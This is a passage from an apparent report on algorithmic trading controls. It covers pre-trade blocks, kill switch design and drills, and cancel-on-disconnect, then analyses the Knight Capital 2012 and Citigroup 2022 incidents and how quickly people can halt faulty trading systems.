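These limits work only if the firm counts its orders correctly. The European Commission requires a firm to include each order in its calculations as soon as it sends the order. FIA recommends that limits on positions also take account of open orders. Suppose a firm owns 10,000 shares, has a limit of 30,000 and sends 250 orders to buy 100 shares each before any of them executes. A check that counted only completed trades would allow all 250, and the firm could end up with 35,000 shares, whereas a check that included open orders would refuse the last 50.

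Missing information should stop an order too. FIA recommends that systems refuse orders for any instrument that has no size limit, since otherwise an empty field in a settings file would mean "no limit". It also recommends checking incoming market data and blocking orders if prices look stale. An algorithm that receives no new prices for ten seconds may be working correctly but still send orders at prices that no longer reflect the market.

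ESMA divides pre-trade controls into hard and soft blocks. A hard block rejects the order, while a soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold and lets them proceed. With a hard block at 10,000 shares and a soft block at 5,000, a trader who enters 6,000 gets a warning, and one who enters 60,000 has the order rejected. RTS 6 requires the firms it covers to have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

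A trader should not be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings, getting a colleague's consent or splitting the order. ESMA does not accept a limit as a hard block if the trading desk can override it. Article 15 allows a firm to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, and the risk function must first verify that specific trade and a designated person must authorise it.

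Soft blocks depend on someone paying attention. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss one, such as re-entering the order's details. This works for a person placing a few orders by hand, but a soft block on an automated strategy has to hold the order until someone responds, because a warning that the software can dismiss by itself gives no protection. ESMA also wants repeated triggers to alert the staff who monitor trading, since ten warnings in a minute may be the first sign of a fault that has not yet reached a hard limit. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released each order and that a supervisor later review the reasons.

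### The halt sequence

When the automatic limits have not stopped a fault, the order of the remaining steps matters.

1. Block new orders at the gateway, and discard any that are waiting there.
2. Send a mass cancel to every venue where the firm has open orders.
3. Drop the trading session once the venue has confirmed the cancellations, or immediately if the system does not respond.
4. Confirm with the venue, through a separate channel, that no orders remain.
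5. Reconcile the firm's records with the venue's, including trades that executed during the halt, and calculate the position.

If the firm cancels first, a faulty algorithm can replace the orders before anyone blocks it. If the firm drops the session first, it may leave its orders in the market and lose the connection it needs to withdraw them. It may also miss messages reporting which orders have executed.

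While a firm's kill switch at CME Group is active, the exchange rejects the firm's requests to cancel individual orders or check their status, according to CME Group's *Message Impact*. A firm that activates the switch therefore can't use its usual session to cancel orders one by one or find out which are still open.

Two broader instructions still get through: one cancels all the firm's orders on a matching engine, and the other cancels all its quotes. CME Group allows them because they may cover exchanges to which the switch does not apply. A market maker should send the second instruction as part of step 2, because the kill switch leaves mass quotes in place.

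A firm that uses a kill switch cannot assume its orders are cancelled until the exchange confirms it, because exchanges do not guarantee the result. CME Group, for example, provides its switch on a "best-efforts basis" and asks users to contact its support centre to confirm the status of their orders.

Suppose the firm with 10,000 shares activates its switch while it has 500 open orders of 100 shares each. The venue confirms 470 cancellations and reports that 18 purchases and 6 sales executed first. The firm has no reply about the other 6 orders. Its confirmed position is 11,200 shares, but its true position could be from 10,600, if all 6 were sales that executed, to 11,800, if all were purchases that executed. If it sold 11,800 shares to be safe, it could end up owing as many as 1,200. It should first find out what happened to the 6 orders, either from the venue or from its drop copy, the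 exchange's separate report of the firm's trades.

RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own records with information from venues, brokers and clearing firms in real time wherever they provide it in real time. A firm that does this every day will have much less to sort out in an emergency. FIA adds that frequent reconciliation can give early warning of a fault, since a mismatch may appear before any limit is breached.

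### Orders that execute while a cancellation is on its way

A cancellation takes effect only when it reaches the matching engine, which might take 20 microseconds for a firm with servers in the exchange's data centre. If a matching sell order reaches the engine 15 microseconds after the firm sends the cancellation, the firm's buy order executes and the cancellation arrives 5 microseconds too late. This can happen even when every system is working correctly, because the exchange processes messages in the order they arrive.

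Congestion makes this much more likely. At Deutsche Börse's typical matching rate of about 300 messages per millisecond, a cancellation with 3,000 messages ahead of it would wait 10 milliseconds, 500 times as long as the 20-microsecond journey. Runaway algorithms and sharp price moves both create queues, so cancellations are slowest in the situations where firms most need them.

If a firm uses several sessions, a new order sent through a busy one can arrive after a mass cancel sent through a quiet one, and join the book after the firm believes it has cleared its orders. Blocking new orders first reduces this risk but cannot recall orders that have already left the gateway, so the firm should send a second mass cancel a moment after the first.

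Even the exchange's confirmations can be incomplete. CME Group's *Mass Quotes* gives the example of a market maker that sends 50 quotes, then 25 more, then an instruction to cancel everything. In rare cases, the exchange processes the cancellation before the second group. It cancels the first 50 and confirms this, then ignores the other 25 because their timestamp shows that they are out of sequence. No quotes remain in the book, but the market maker has received no message about the last 25. A trading system therefore can't tell from the lack of a message alone whether a quote is live or cancelled.

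### Cancel-on-disconnect

Cancel-on-disconnect covers cases where the firm can no longer send a cancellation. The exchange and the firm's system send each other short "heartbeat" messages when they have nothing else to send. As CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* explains, if the exchange receives nothing for longer than the interval the firm has chosen, it sends a test message. If it still receives nothing by the end of another interval, it closes the connection and starts cancelling orders. With a 10-second interval, the firm's orders could stay in the market for about 20 seconds after its system failed. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* describes a similar service that also waits for two silent intervals of at least 5 seconds each, so the wait is at least 10 seconds. A short interval gives faster protection but can cancel good orders after a brief network problem.

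Cancel-on-disconnect protects against a firm that stops communicating with the exchange, but not against a faulty algorithm whose connection is working. The algorithm's server continues to send heartbeats, so nothing triggers the cancellation.

Several kinds of disconnection also do not trigger CME's service, including a normal logout and a switch to a back-up connection. A shutdown program that logs out normally could therefore leave orders in the market that a crash would have removed. CME Group excludes orders that stay valid beyond the day, whereas Cboe lets each firm choose whether to include them. If the connection fails during the short period before the open when CME does not accept cancellations, the service runs but cancels nothing. The firm must then wait for the market's state to change and cancel the orders itself. For planned shutdowns, CME Group's *Risk Management Services*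 lists a separate function, "cancel on conclusion", that removes working orders when a session ends.

Firms that trade through a broker may not have this protection. The exchange monitors its connection with the broker, which can keep working when the client's connection to the broker has failed. FIA reports that brokers do not usually pass on a cancellation in this situation, so the client has to ask the broker to cancel its orders by hand.

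### The main design choices

A firm can stop its system through software or by cutting the network connection. Software can block new orders, cancel existing ones and report the results, but only if it is still working. Cutting the connection stops even a program that no longer responds to commands, but does not by itself cancel the program's existing orders. CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)* warns that after CME closes a port or blocks a range of network addresses, orders already entered will remain active unless cancel-on-disconnect is on. A firm without that service must cancel them through the kill switch, CME's separate order-management tool or the telephone. It makes sense to turn on cancel-on-disconnect in advance, try the software first and cut the connection only if the software fails.

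The switch also needs a path that does not depend on the system it stops. FIA recommends that exchanges provide a way to view and cancel orders that is independent of the firm's trading connection. This helps if the trading server has crashed, but not if a network failure has cut off the whole building, because the risk manager's screen will also have lost its connection. FIA points out that cancel-on-disconnect is then the only mechanical way to remove the orders. A firm should therefore check whether the two paths share a server, network line, login system or power supply. A mobile phone with the exchange's support number saved is a crude second path that shares none of these.

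A selective halt does less damage to the firm's business than a total one, but it requires more knowledge and sometimes more time. At CME Group, an administrator can stop the whole firm with one instruction, but must otherwise send a separate instruction for each session they want to stop. A selective halt is worthwhile when the firm knows which strategy is at fault. If nobody knows, it is usually safer to stop everything and restart the healthy strategies one at a time, unless the halt would leave the firm with a dangerous position.

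Exchanges are automating some of these wider halts. FX News Group's *CME Group to introduce new MQP Session Linking functionality* reported plans for the second quarter of 2026 to let options market makers link their sessions. If the exchange's automatic quote protection triggers in one session, it cancels the quotes in all the linked sessions. The market maker no longer has to work out whether the problem has spread, but a false alarm also cancels all those quotes.

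More people should be able to stop trading than to restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original fault, while a mistaken halt usually makes the firm miss some trades. Access still needs limits. FIA recommends that exchanges register each firm's authorised staff and warn them of the consequences before they activate the switch. The European Commission requires firms to limit how many people have critical access to their systems and to be able to trace what those people do.

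Under CME's rules, each halt stays in place until someone lifts it at the level where it was imposed. If a clearing firm and a trading firm have both stopped the same session, both must release it. But within one trading firm, any administrator can lift a halt that a colleague imposed, so a firm that wants two people to agree before trading resumes must enforce that rule itself.

Cboe's documents differ on who can restart trading on its futures exchange after a kill switch is used. Its kill-switch page directs all resets to the exchange's trade desk, whereas Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary* says the firm that activated the switch can also reset it through the web portal. A firm should find out which applies before it needs to use the switch. According to Cboe, the block also expires automatically when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment. If the firm has not fixed the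 fault by then, its algorithm could start trading again without anyone deciding that it should. The firm's own block should therefore stay on until someone removes it, even after a server restart.

### A drill that proves the switch works

A useful kill switch drill recreates a real fault to test how many orders would escape and whether the switch would work on an overloaded system. Pressing the switch in a quiet market and seeing the orders cancelled shows only that it is connected to the exchange.

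The European Commission requires firms to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from the live one, and exchanges provide suitable environments. CME Group's user manual *AutoCert+ Cancel on Behalf* covers scripted tests for cancelling and unblocking in a dedicated certification environment. Cboe offered its programmable kill switch for testing before launch, according to FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API*.

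The firm first injects a fault, for example by running a copy of a strategy with an error that makes it send the same order 250 times a second. Another program should trade against some of those orders, because the test cannot reveal missing trades if no orders execute. The staff on duty should not know when the fault will start. The firm then times each stage using synchronised clocks.

| Stage | What to time | Sign of a problem |
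|---|---|---|
| Detection | First harmful order to first alert | More than five seconds, or no alert |
| Decision | Alert to use of the switch | Nobody knows who has the authority |
| Block | Use of the switch to the last new order the venue accepts | New orders continue through another route |
| Cancellation | Use of the switch to the removal of the last open order | Some orders have no confirmation |
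| Reconciliation | Removal of the last order to an agreed position | The firm's record and the venue's still differ |

The halt time is the sum of the first four stages. The firm should also count the orders that the venue accepts after someone has used the switch, and any that execute after that moment. If CME Group's block took 0.8 seconds, an algorithm sending 250 orders per second could get another 200 into the market, worth $1 million at $5,000 each. A block at the firm's own gateway that took 10 milliseconds would let through two or three. This is a strong reason to use the gateway first and the exchange's switch as a back-up.

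Next, the firm repeats the drill at peak load. Under Article 10 of RTS 6, the annual stress test must cover the kill functionality as well as the trading system, using twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trading from the previous six months. ESMA accepts that doubling the number of messages is fairly simple, while testing the full cycle from order to settlement is harder. Twice the past peak may be too low. A firm that has never sent more than 50 orders per second would pass at 100, but a runaway algorithm could send the full 250 that an exchange session allows. The firm should test at the highest rate its connections permit and judge the switch by its worst result rather than its average.

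Further runs can disable one component at a time. The firm might freeze the strategy while its connection stays active, disconnect the main network, or activate the switch when the exchange is not accepting cancellations. It should also run the drill when the person who normally operates the switch is away.

The last part of the test is the restart. Staff should try to resume trading without authority, to check that the system prevents it. They should restart the server to check that the block on trading stays in place, and then lift the block properly to check that no old orders leave the queue. The strategy should return with low limits on its orders and positions, much as RTS 6 requires when a firm first deploys an algorithm.

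CME's scripted test cases use a clear order book, so they show little about queues or competition from other traders. A small live test can fill part of this gap. The FCA found that firms already send small pilot trades to check new algorithms in the market. A firm could test its kill switch similarly by placing a few small orders far from the current price and using the switch to cancel them. This would give a realistic cancellation time with little risk of a trade.

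RTS 6 requires firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting down an algorithm. ESMA expects them to test pre-trade controls before use, after major changes to the controls' own algorithm, and after any event that suggests the controls are not working as intended. It also wants firms to record how often each control triggers. If a limit has not triggered for two years, the firm may be trading carefully, or the limit may be too high to stop anything.

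### What supervisors have found

ESMA's 2024 review concerned pre-trade controls, and its briefing doesn't say how many firms had each weakness. The guidance that followed suggests where supervisors saw problems. ESMA explained that a block the trading desk can override is not a hard block, that checking only the small "child" orders is not enough, and that firms should not rely solely on a venue's controls or let a supplier set the limits. Any of these mistakes could leave a firm with controls that satisfy a checklist but fail in an emergency.

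The FCA's 2025 review covered ten firms that trade with their own money, and all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. It found weaknesses mainly in how firms assigned responsibility for the controls and tested their algorithms. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls, and some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them. In an emergency, staff could lose time working out whom to call. Compliance staff at some firms did not understand the controls well, which would make it harder for them to insist on a halt when a trader disagreed.

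Some firms updated their test simulations quickly after each new episode of market stress, but others used unsophisticated tests or did not appear to consider a wide range of conditions. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. Some annual self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as the rules on outsourcing. The FCA required two of the ten firms to attest formally that they were making improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). By September 2025, it had made no further data requests to follow up the review.

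In the US, FINRA found that some firms had set their limits unreasonably high and that others exempted certain types of order from their price checks. It also criticised weak procedures for temporary increases, including failing to ensure that limits returned to their earlier values. A broker that raises a client's limit from $2 million to $20 million for one large trade and forgets to lower it has in effect removed the control. FINRA recommends reversing temporary increases automatically and regularly testing whether hard blocks trigger.

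None of the three regulators reported how long any firm took to stop its orders, or how many orders still reached the market. Their reviews are good evidence that most firms have the required controls and that some manage them poorly, but little evidence of how well a kill switch would work during a real fault.

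## How long it takes a person to stop a faulty system

Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its faulty orders in 2012, and Citigroup took almost 14 minutes to cancel a mistaken sale in 2022. At both firms, warnings appeared before the first harmful order reached the market. These cases and research on industrial alarms suggest that a well-prepared person can stop an obvious fault in one to five minutes. Only automatic controls can realistically meet a limit of a few seconds.

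### From the first harmful order to the halt

Stopping a system by hand involves six stages, from the first harmful order to confirmation that no more can execute:

1. Detection: a person or a monitoring system picks up a sign of the fault, such as a position that is growing too quickly.
2. Alert: the warning reaches someone who is responsible for responding to it.
3. Understanding: that person works out whether the warning is genuine and where the problem is.
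4. Authority: someone with the power to stop trading decides to do so.
5. Execution: staff activate the switch, and the venue blocks new orders and removes existing ones.
6. Confirmation: the venue reports that no orders remain.

The halt time ends when the last order is gone, usually just before confirmation arrives. If the confirmation shows that some orders remain, the halt time is still running and staff must return to an earlier stage. An automatic limit goes straight from detection to execution, skipping the three stages that depend on people.

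A simple formula gives a first estimate of what a delay costs:

loss ≈ average loss rate × halt time

A firm that loses $2 million a minute and takes three minutes to stop its faulty system loses about $6 million. Knight lost money much faster, and its case also shows why this calculation needs care.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fault began with code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to the market. It had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The SEC's settlement order, *In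 the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what followed.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on August 1. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once activated it. From July 27 Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On the eighth server, the flag would still activate Power Peg.

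The first warning came at about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do any damage. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

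When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router.

Senior staff at Knight noticed almost at once that large positions were building up in an account the firm used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

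Knight's technology team then tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, at about 10:15, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 per second. Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of 74 others, and it eventually lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

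Knight detected its growing positions quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand them. But staff could have disconnected the router without knowing about Power Peg. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide them in a serious incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router handled roughly 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' orders, but that would almost certainly have cost less than $10 million a minute.

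### What each minute costs

Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. Suppose a fault loses another firm money at the same rate. The firm's system takes 5 seconds to produce an alert, a member of staff takes 20 seconds to read and understand it, reaching someone with authority takes another 60 seconds, and cancelling the orders takes 2 seconds. The halt time is 87 seconds and the loss is about $15 million.

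| Halt time | Estimated loss at $10 million a minute |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.8 million |
| 60 seconds | $10 million |
| 87 seconds | $14.5 million |
| 5 minutes | $50 million |
| 45 minutes | $450 million |

Reaching someone with the authority to stop trading takes more than two-thirds of the 87 seconds. If the person who reads the alert can stop trading without asking anyone, the halt takes 27 seconds and the loss falls to $4.5 million. Making the cancellation instant would save only about $330,000. A firm in this position would therefore gain far more by changing who may use the switch than by buying a faster one.

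The formula is least reliable when the loss rate changes during the incident. The SEC gives Knight's total loss but doesn't break it down by minute, so the loss in the first 87 seconds could have been well above or below $15 million. If the loss rate had started at zero and risen steadily, as it might when a position keeps growing, the loss after 87 seconds would have been only about $0.5 million. If half the total had been lost at a steady rate over the first five minutes, it would have been about $67 million.

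The formula also leaves out losses after the halt. When Knight stopped its orders, it held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion in total. Closing them at prices 1% worse would have cost about another $66 million, the same as roughly six and a half more minutes of faulty trading at the average rate.

For some errors, how quickly a person stops the system hardly matters. If a firm sells 100,000 shares in a single order at $5 below their value, it loses $500,000 as soon as the order executes, and stopping the system a second later recovers none of it.

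With a working automatic limit, the loss no longer depends on how long a person takes to stop the system. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so the $2 million limit that Knight had never connected to its orders could have stopped the trading in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

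### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of as the value in dollars. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), though the bank's controls caught most of the error.

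A second failure kept the trader from noticing the first. The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, but the price feed was unavailable and the system had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which was close to the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list. A final confirmation window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

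| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended other orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The remaining orders stayed free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
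| Shares that Citigroup actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks could stop individual orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but none applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a basket-level block since 2013. At the time of the error, that block was set at $4 billion and would have stopped all 349 orders. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

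The trader's choice of algorithm also limited the damage. The algorithm spreads each order over the day in line with normal trading volumes, so the market never received the full $189 billion at once. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup's first orders went out at 08:56:40. Within six seconds, the system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate them. As European markets fell, staff on that desk called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. They did not initially connect the fall with one of the bank's own orders.

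A separate team was responsible for spotting disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024), a parallel decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

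The trader found the error at 09:07 while checking a different system for an unrelated reason. That system should have shown a long exposure of about $1.1 billion in shares, but it showed a short exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order-entry system and cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, "after several attempts".

The halt took 13 minutes and 50 seconds, about ten of which passed before anyone recognised the problem. The other three and a half minutes are more surprising, because the person who recognised the error could also cancel the orders and did not need to find someone with authority. A firm that plans for a two-second cancellation should allow for a failed first attempt.

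Citigroup lost an average of about $3.5 million a minute. By the formula's estimate, the loss would have been about $5 million if the covering desk had responded to the first alerts and stopped the orders in 87 seconds. The FCA and the PRA fined the bank a total of almost £62 million, more than the trading loss.

### How quickly people respond to alarms

Much of the evidence on responses to alarms comes from chemical plants and pipelines, where operators also watch screens for signs of trouble in an automated system. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes tests in which professional operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm when alarms were least frequent and almost 26 when they were most frequent. A queue began to form when 30 alarms arrived in ten minutes, or one every 20 seconds, which is less time than the operators needed to deal with each.

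More complicated problems take longer. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports an estimate of about 49 seconds per alarm, based on video recordings of operators handling upsets in realistic simulators. Honeywell raises this to about one minute per alarm during a burst to allow for mental workload, since people should not be busy more than 80% of the time.

Based on these figures, 20 seconds is a reasonable estimate for reading and understanding a single clear alert, but rather optimistic for anything more confusing. Operators in a test expect alarms and have nothing else to do. Traders also risk losing money whichever way they decide, because halting a healthy system can be expensive.

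Working through Citigroup's 284 alerts at 19 to 26 seconds each would have taken one and a half to two hours. But the monitoring screen showed that they all came from one desk and one trader, so one look could have been enough to prompt a phone call. A better system would combine such alerts into one message that gives the trader's name and the total value. Removing alerts is less reliable. For example, software hid 226 suspensions from Citigroup's other monitoring team.

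How fast alarms arrive may matter more than what proportion of them are important. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. presented people with alarms every one, four or eight seconds, with 2%, 6% or 10% of them requiring attention. The rate affected how well people detected the important alarms, but the proportion did not. How a screen arranges alarms can matter too. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, a pipeline control-room experiment, found a significant difference between chronological and categorical displays at 20 alarms in ten minutes.

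Citigroup had an earlier problem with how its screens presented alerts. In May 2018, an exchange rejected two matching orders from the bank, one to buy and one to sell about 3.5 million shares, because they were too large. Staff worked through the alerts in sequence because the software did not rank them by size or link related orders. They resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert for the sale until after the closing auction. The PRA puts the loss at $2.7 million.

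Knight had not made it anyone's job to respond to the emails, so faster reaction times would not have helped. The staff who received them were not overloaded, since 97 messages in 89 minutes is about 11 every ten minutes, a rate that the plant operators could have handled.

Safety engineers are cautious about relying on people even when there is plenty of time. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, suggests assuming a 90% chance that an operator will respond successfully to a dangerous situation. That estimate applies only if there are ample signs of trouble, the operator has been trained, someone is always watching, and there are more than 20 minutes to act. Shutting down a chemical plant is harder than cancelling orders, so the 20-minute figure does not apply directly to trading. But a firm that relies on a person to stop a fault should still expect that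 person to fail sometimes.

### Price moves that end before anyone can react

Some market events end before a person could recognise them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. In each one, the price moved by more than 0.8% and changed at least ten times in the same direction. The research appeared in a scientific journal in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

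A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, a person needs at least about one second to notice a signal and physically react to it. Johnson and colleagues found that the statistical pattern of price moves changed at around these durations. Moves lasting more than a second followed the kind of distribution that researchers had found over longer periods. Shorter moves did not, and they were much more common.

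They explain this as a change from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase". In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price movements, recorded only as up or down, and there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies for responding to them. Very fast algorithms have time to consider only a little information, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, 1,000 algorithms must share 16 strategies, so many will buy or sell at the same moment and cause a sudden jump in price. This crowding is rare when strategies outnumber traders.

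Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) dispute this explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months. The events lasted an average of 413 milliseconds, and 68% of them began with intermarket sweep orders. A trader who uses this type of order takes responsibility for sending separate orders to the best prices at other exchanges, so the exchange that receives it can execute it immediately. US rules protect only the best price at each exchange, so a large sweep order can run through a series of worse prices at one exchange while better ones remain available elsewhere.

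Johnson and colleagues argued that a rule about crashes was unlikely to be the cause, since upward spikes were just as common. Sweep orders could still be the cause, because they can push a price in either direction. However, Golub and colleagues could not classify 28% of the events, and algorithms may have sent many of the sweep orders.

*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) also found that a single large order moved the best available price by at least 0.5% in about 60% of the events it studied from 2007 and 2008. A person could have placed such an order, so these events need not have involved algorithms reacting to each other. But the data recorded times only to the nearest second, a serious weakness in a study of events this short.

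More recent work with much finer timing supports the view that a shortage of orders is usually the cause of sudden price jumps. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) covers 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and reports 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines accounted for 444 of the 2021 events, all on one day during a surge in its share price. The largest price jumps tended to involve relatively little trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events began. Cancelled orders can leave gaps in the order book, and an ordinary trade can then move the price a long way. By this account, it matters little whether a person or a machine sent the order.

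The evidence now favours thin order books and large orders as the explanation for these events over Johnson and colleagues' crowding model, though none of the studies could identify the traders involved. Johnson and colleagues' point about timing holds whatever the cause. An event that lasts 413 milliseconds is over before even a chess grandmaster would have understood it. A person who presses a kill switch a second later may be reacting to a price that has already recovered. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost completely reversed after a single trade. Pre-trade limits on price and size can prevent some of these events.

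Trading firms compete on even shorter timescales. When the price of a share changes, firms race to trade against orders that still show the old price, while the owners of those orders race to cancel them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and a one-second human reaction takes at least 100,000 times as long.

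Yet little money is at stake in each of these very fast events. The average race is worth about £2, and there is about one a minute in the shares of each of the UK's 100 largest listed companies. A firm that lost every race in all 100 shares would lose about £200 a minute, a tiny fraction of Knight's rate. How quickly a person must be able to stop a faulty system therefore depends more on how fast it can lose money than on how fast the market moves.

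Aquilina and colleagues also found that even some cancellation messages sent by computers reached the exchange too late. No firm can therefore guarantee that it would comply with a rule requiring it to prevent every trade after it decides to cancel.

### Which limits a person can meet

| Limit, from the first harmful order | Who can meet it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 second | Automatic controls only | A limit connected directly to the firm's orders |
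| 5 seconds | Automatic controls only, in practice | As above; a person has no time to check whether the alert is genuine |
| 60 seconds | A well-prepared person, some of the time | One clear alert, someone watching, and power to act without asking |
| 5 minutes | A well-prepared team, for most obvious faults | Someone with authority within reach, and a second way to cancel |

A person cannot reliably meet a five-second limit. If the alert takes as long as EU rules allow, the five seconds will have passed before anyone sees it. Even with an instant alert, the plant operators' average of 19 seconds is almost four times the limit. Someone who watched a single light and pressed a button whenever it came on could be fast enough, but an automatic control would do the same job better.

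A person could meet a 60-second limit, but with little room for error. The alert would take 5 seconds, the response that Honeywell describes 49 and the cancellation 2, for a total of 56 seconds. Because 49 seconds is an average, many responses would take longer and miss the limit. Anyone who also had to make a one-minute phone call would always miss it. Sixty seconds is therefore a sensible target for drills, but too strict as a legal limit for every incident.

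Five minutes is a more realistic legal limit. The same sequence with a one-minute call takes just under two minutes, which leaves about three minutes for a false start or a failed cancellation. Citigroup's trader needed about three and a half minutes after recognising the error, so the bank could have met the limit if someone had noticed it within 90 seconds. Knight could have met the limit by disconnecting the router when staff first saw the positions growing.

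Five minutes at Knight's rate would still cost $50 million, enough to ruin many firms. A firm should therefore use the loss it can survive to work out how quickly it must stop a faulty system. If it can afford to lose $5 million and its systems could lose $10 million a minute, it has 30 seconds and cannot depend on a person to stop them. It needs either an automatic halt or lower limits on its orders and positions to slow its losses. At $500,000 a minute, it would have ten minutes, enough time for a trained person to act.

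### When the time should start

The choice of starting point for a time limit can change the result completely.

| Starting point | Knight's time to halt | Citigroup's time to halt |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | About 2 hours 14 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| First harmful order | About 45 minutes | 13 minutes 50 seconds |
| First person to notice that something is wrong | About 45 minutes | About 3½ minutes |

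Citigroup would have met a five-minute limit that started when someone noticed the problem, even though its orders had been reaching the market for almost 14 minutes. Such a rule would reward a firm for not watching its systems, and it would be hard to enforce because the starting time would depend on a trader's memory. Starting the limit at the first warning would let a firm delay the start, and could count time before any harm had occurred, as with Knight's emails.

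The best point to start timing is the first harmful order, but a rule has to define "harmful" in a way that a computer can check. For Knight, it could have been the first child order sent after the parent order was complete. For Citigroup, it could have been the first order from a basket that exceeded a fixed value. When every order looks normal on its own, timing could start when the firm's total position or loss crosses a threshold. The regulator or the venue should set or approve that threshold, because a firm could set its own too high.

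The time should start when an order crosses the threshold, even if the firm's alert fails. It should end when no further harmful order can execute, according to the venue's records. Venues can already keep precise enough records. Those from the London Stock Exchange were accurate to a microsecond and included failed cancellations. Citigroup's orders executed in 13 countries, and in a case like that a supervisor would need records from every venue, with synchronised clocks, to find the last order.

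## When stopping makes the loss or the market worse

A firm that stops trading keeps its existing positions and may be unable to hedge them (offset their risk with other trades). How much this harms the firm depends mostly on which parts of its trading it switches off. The market also loses the firm's orders, which may include much of the buying interest in a falling share, and this does more harm when more firms stop at about the same time.

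### A market maker that can no longer hedge

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so the firm that sold the option loses money when the share rises. Suppose a market maker has sold call options on 1 million shares that trade at $50. Each option gains about 50 cents when the share rises $1, so the firm holds 500,000 shares as a hedge. If the share moves a few cents, the firm's gains and losses cancel out.

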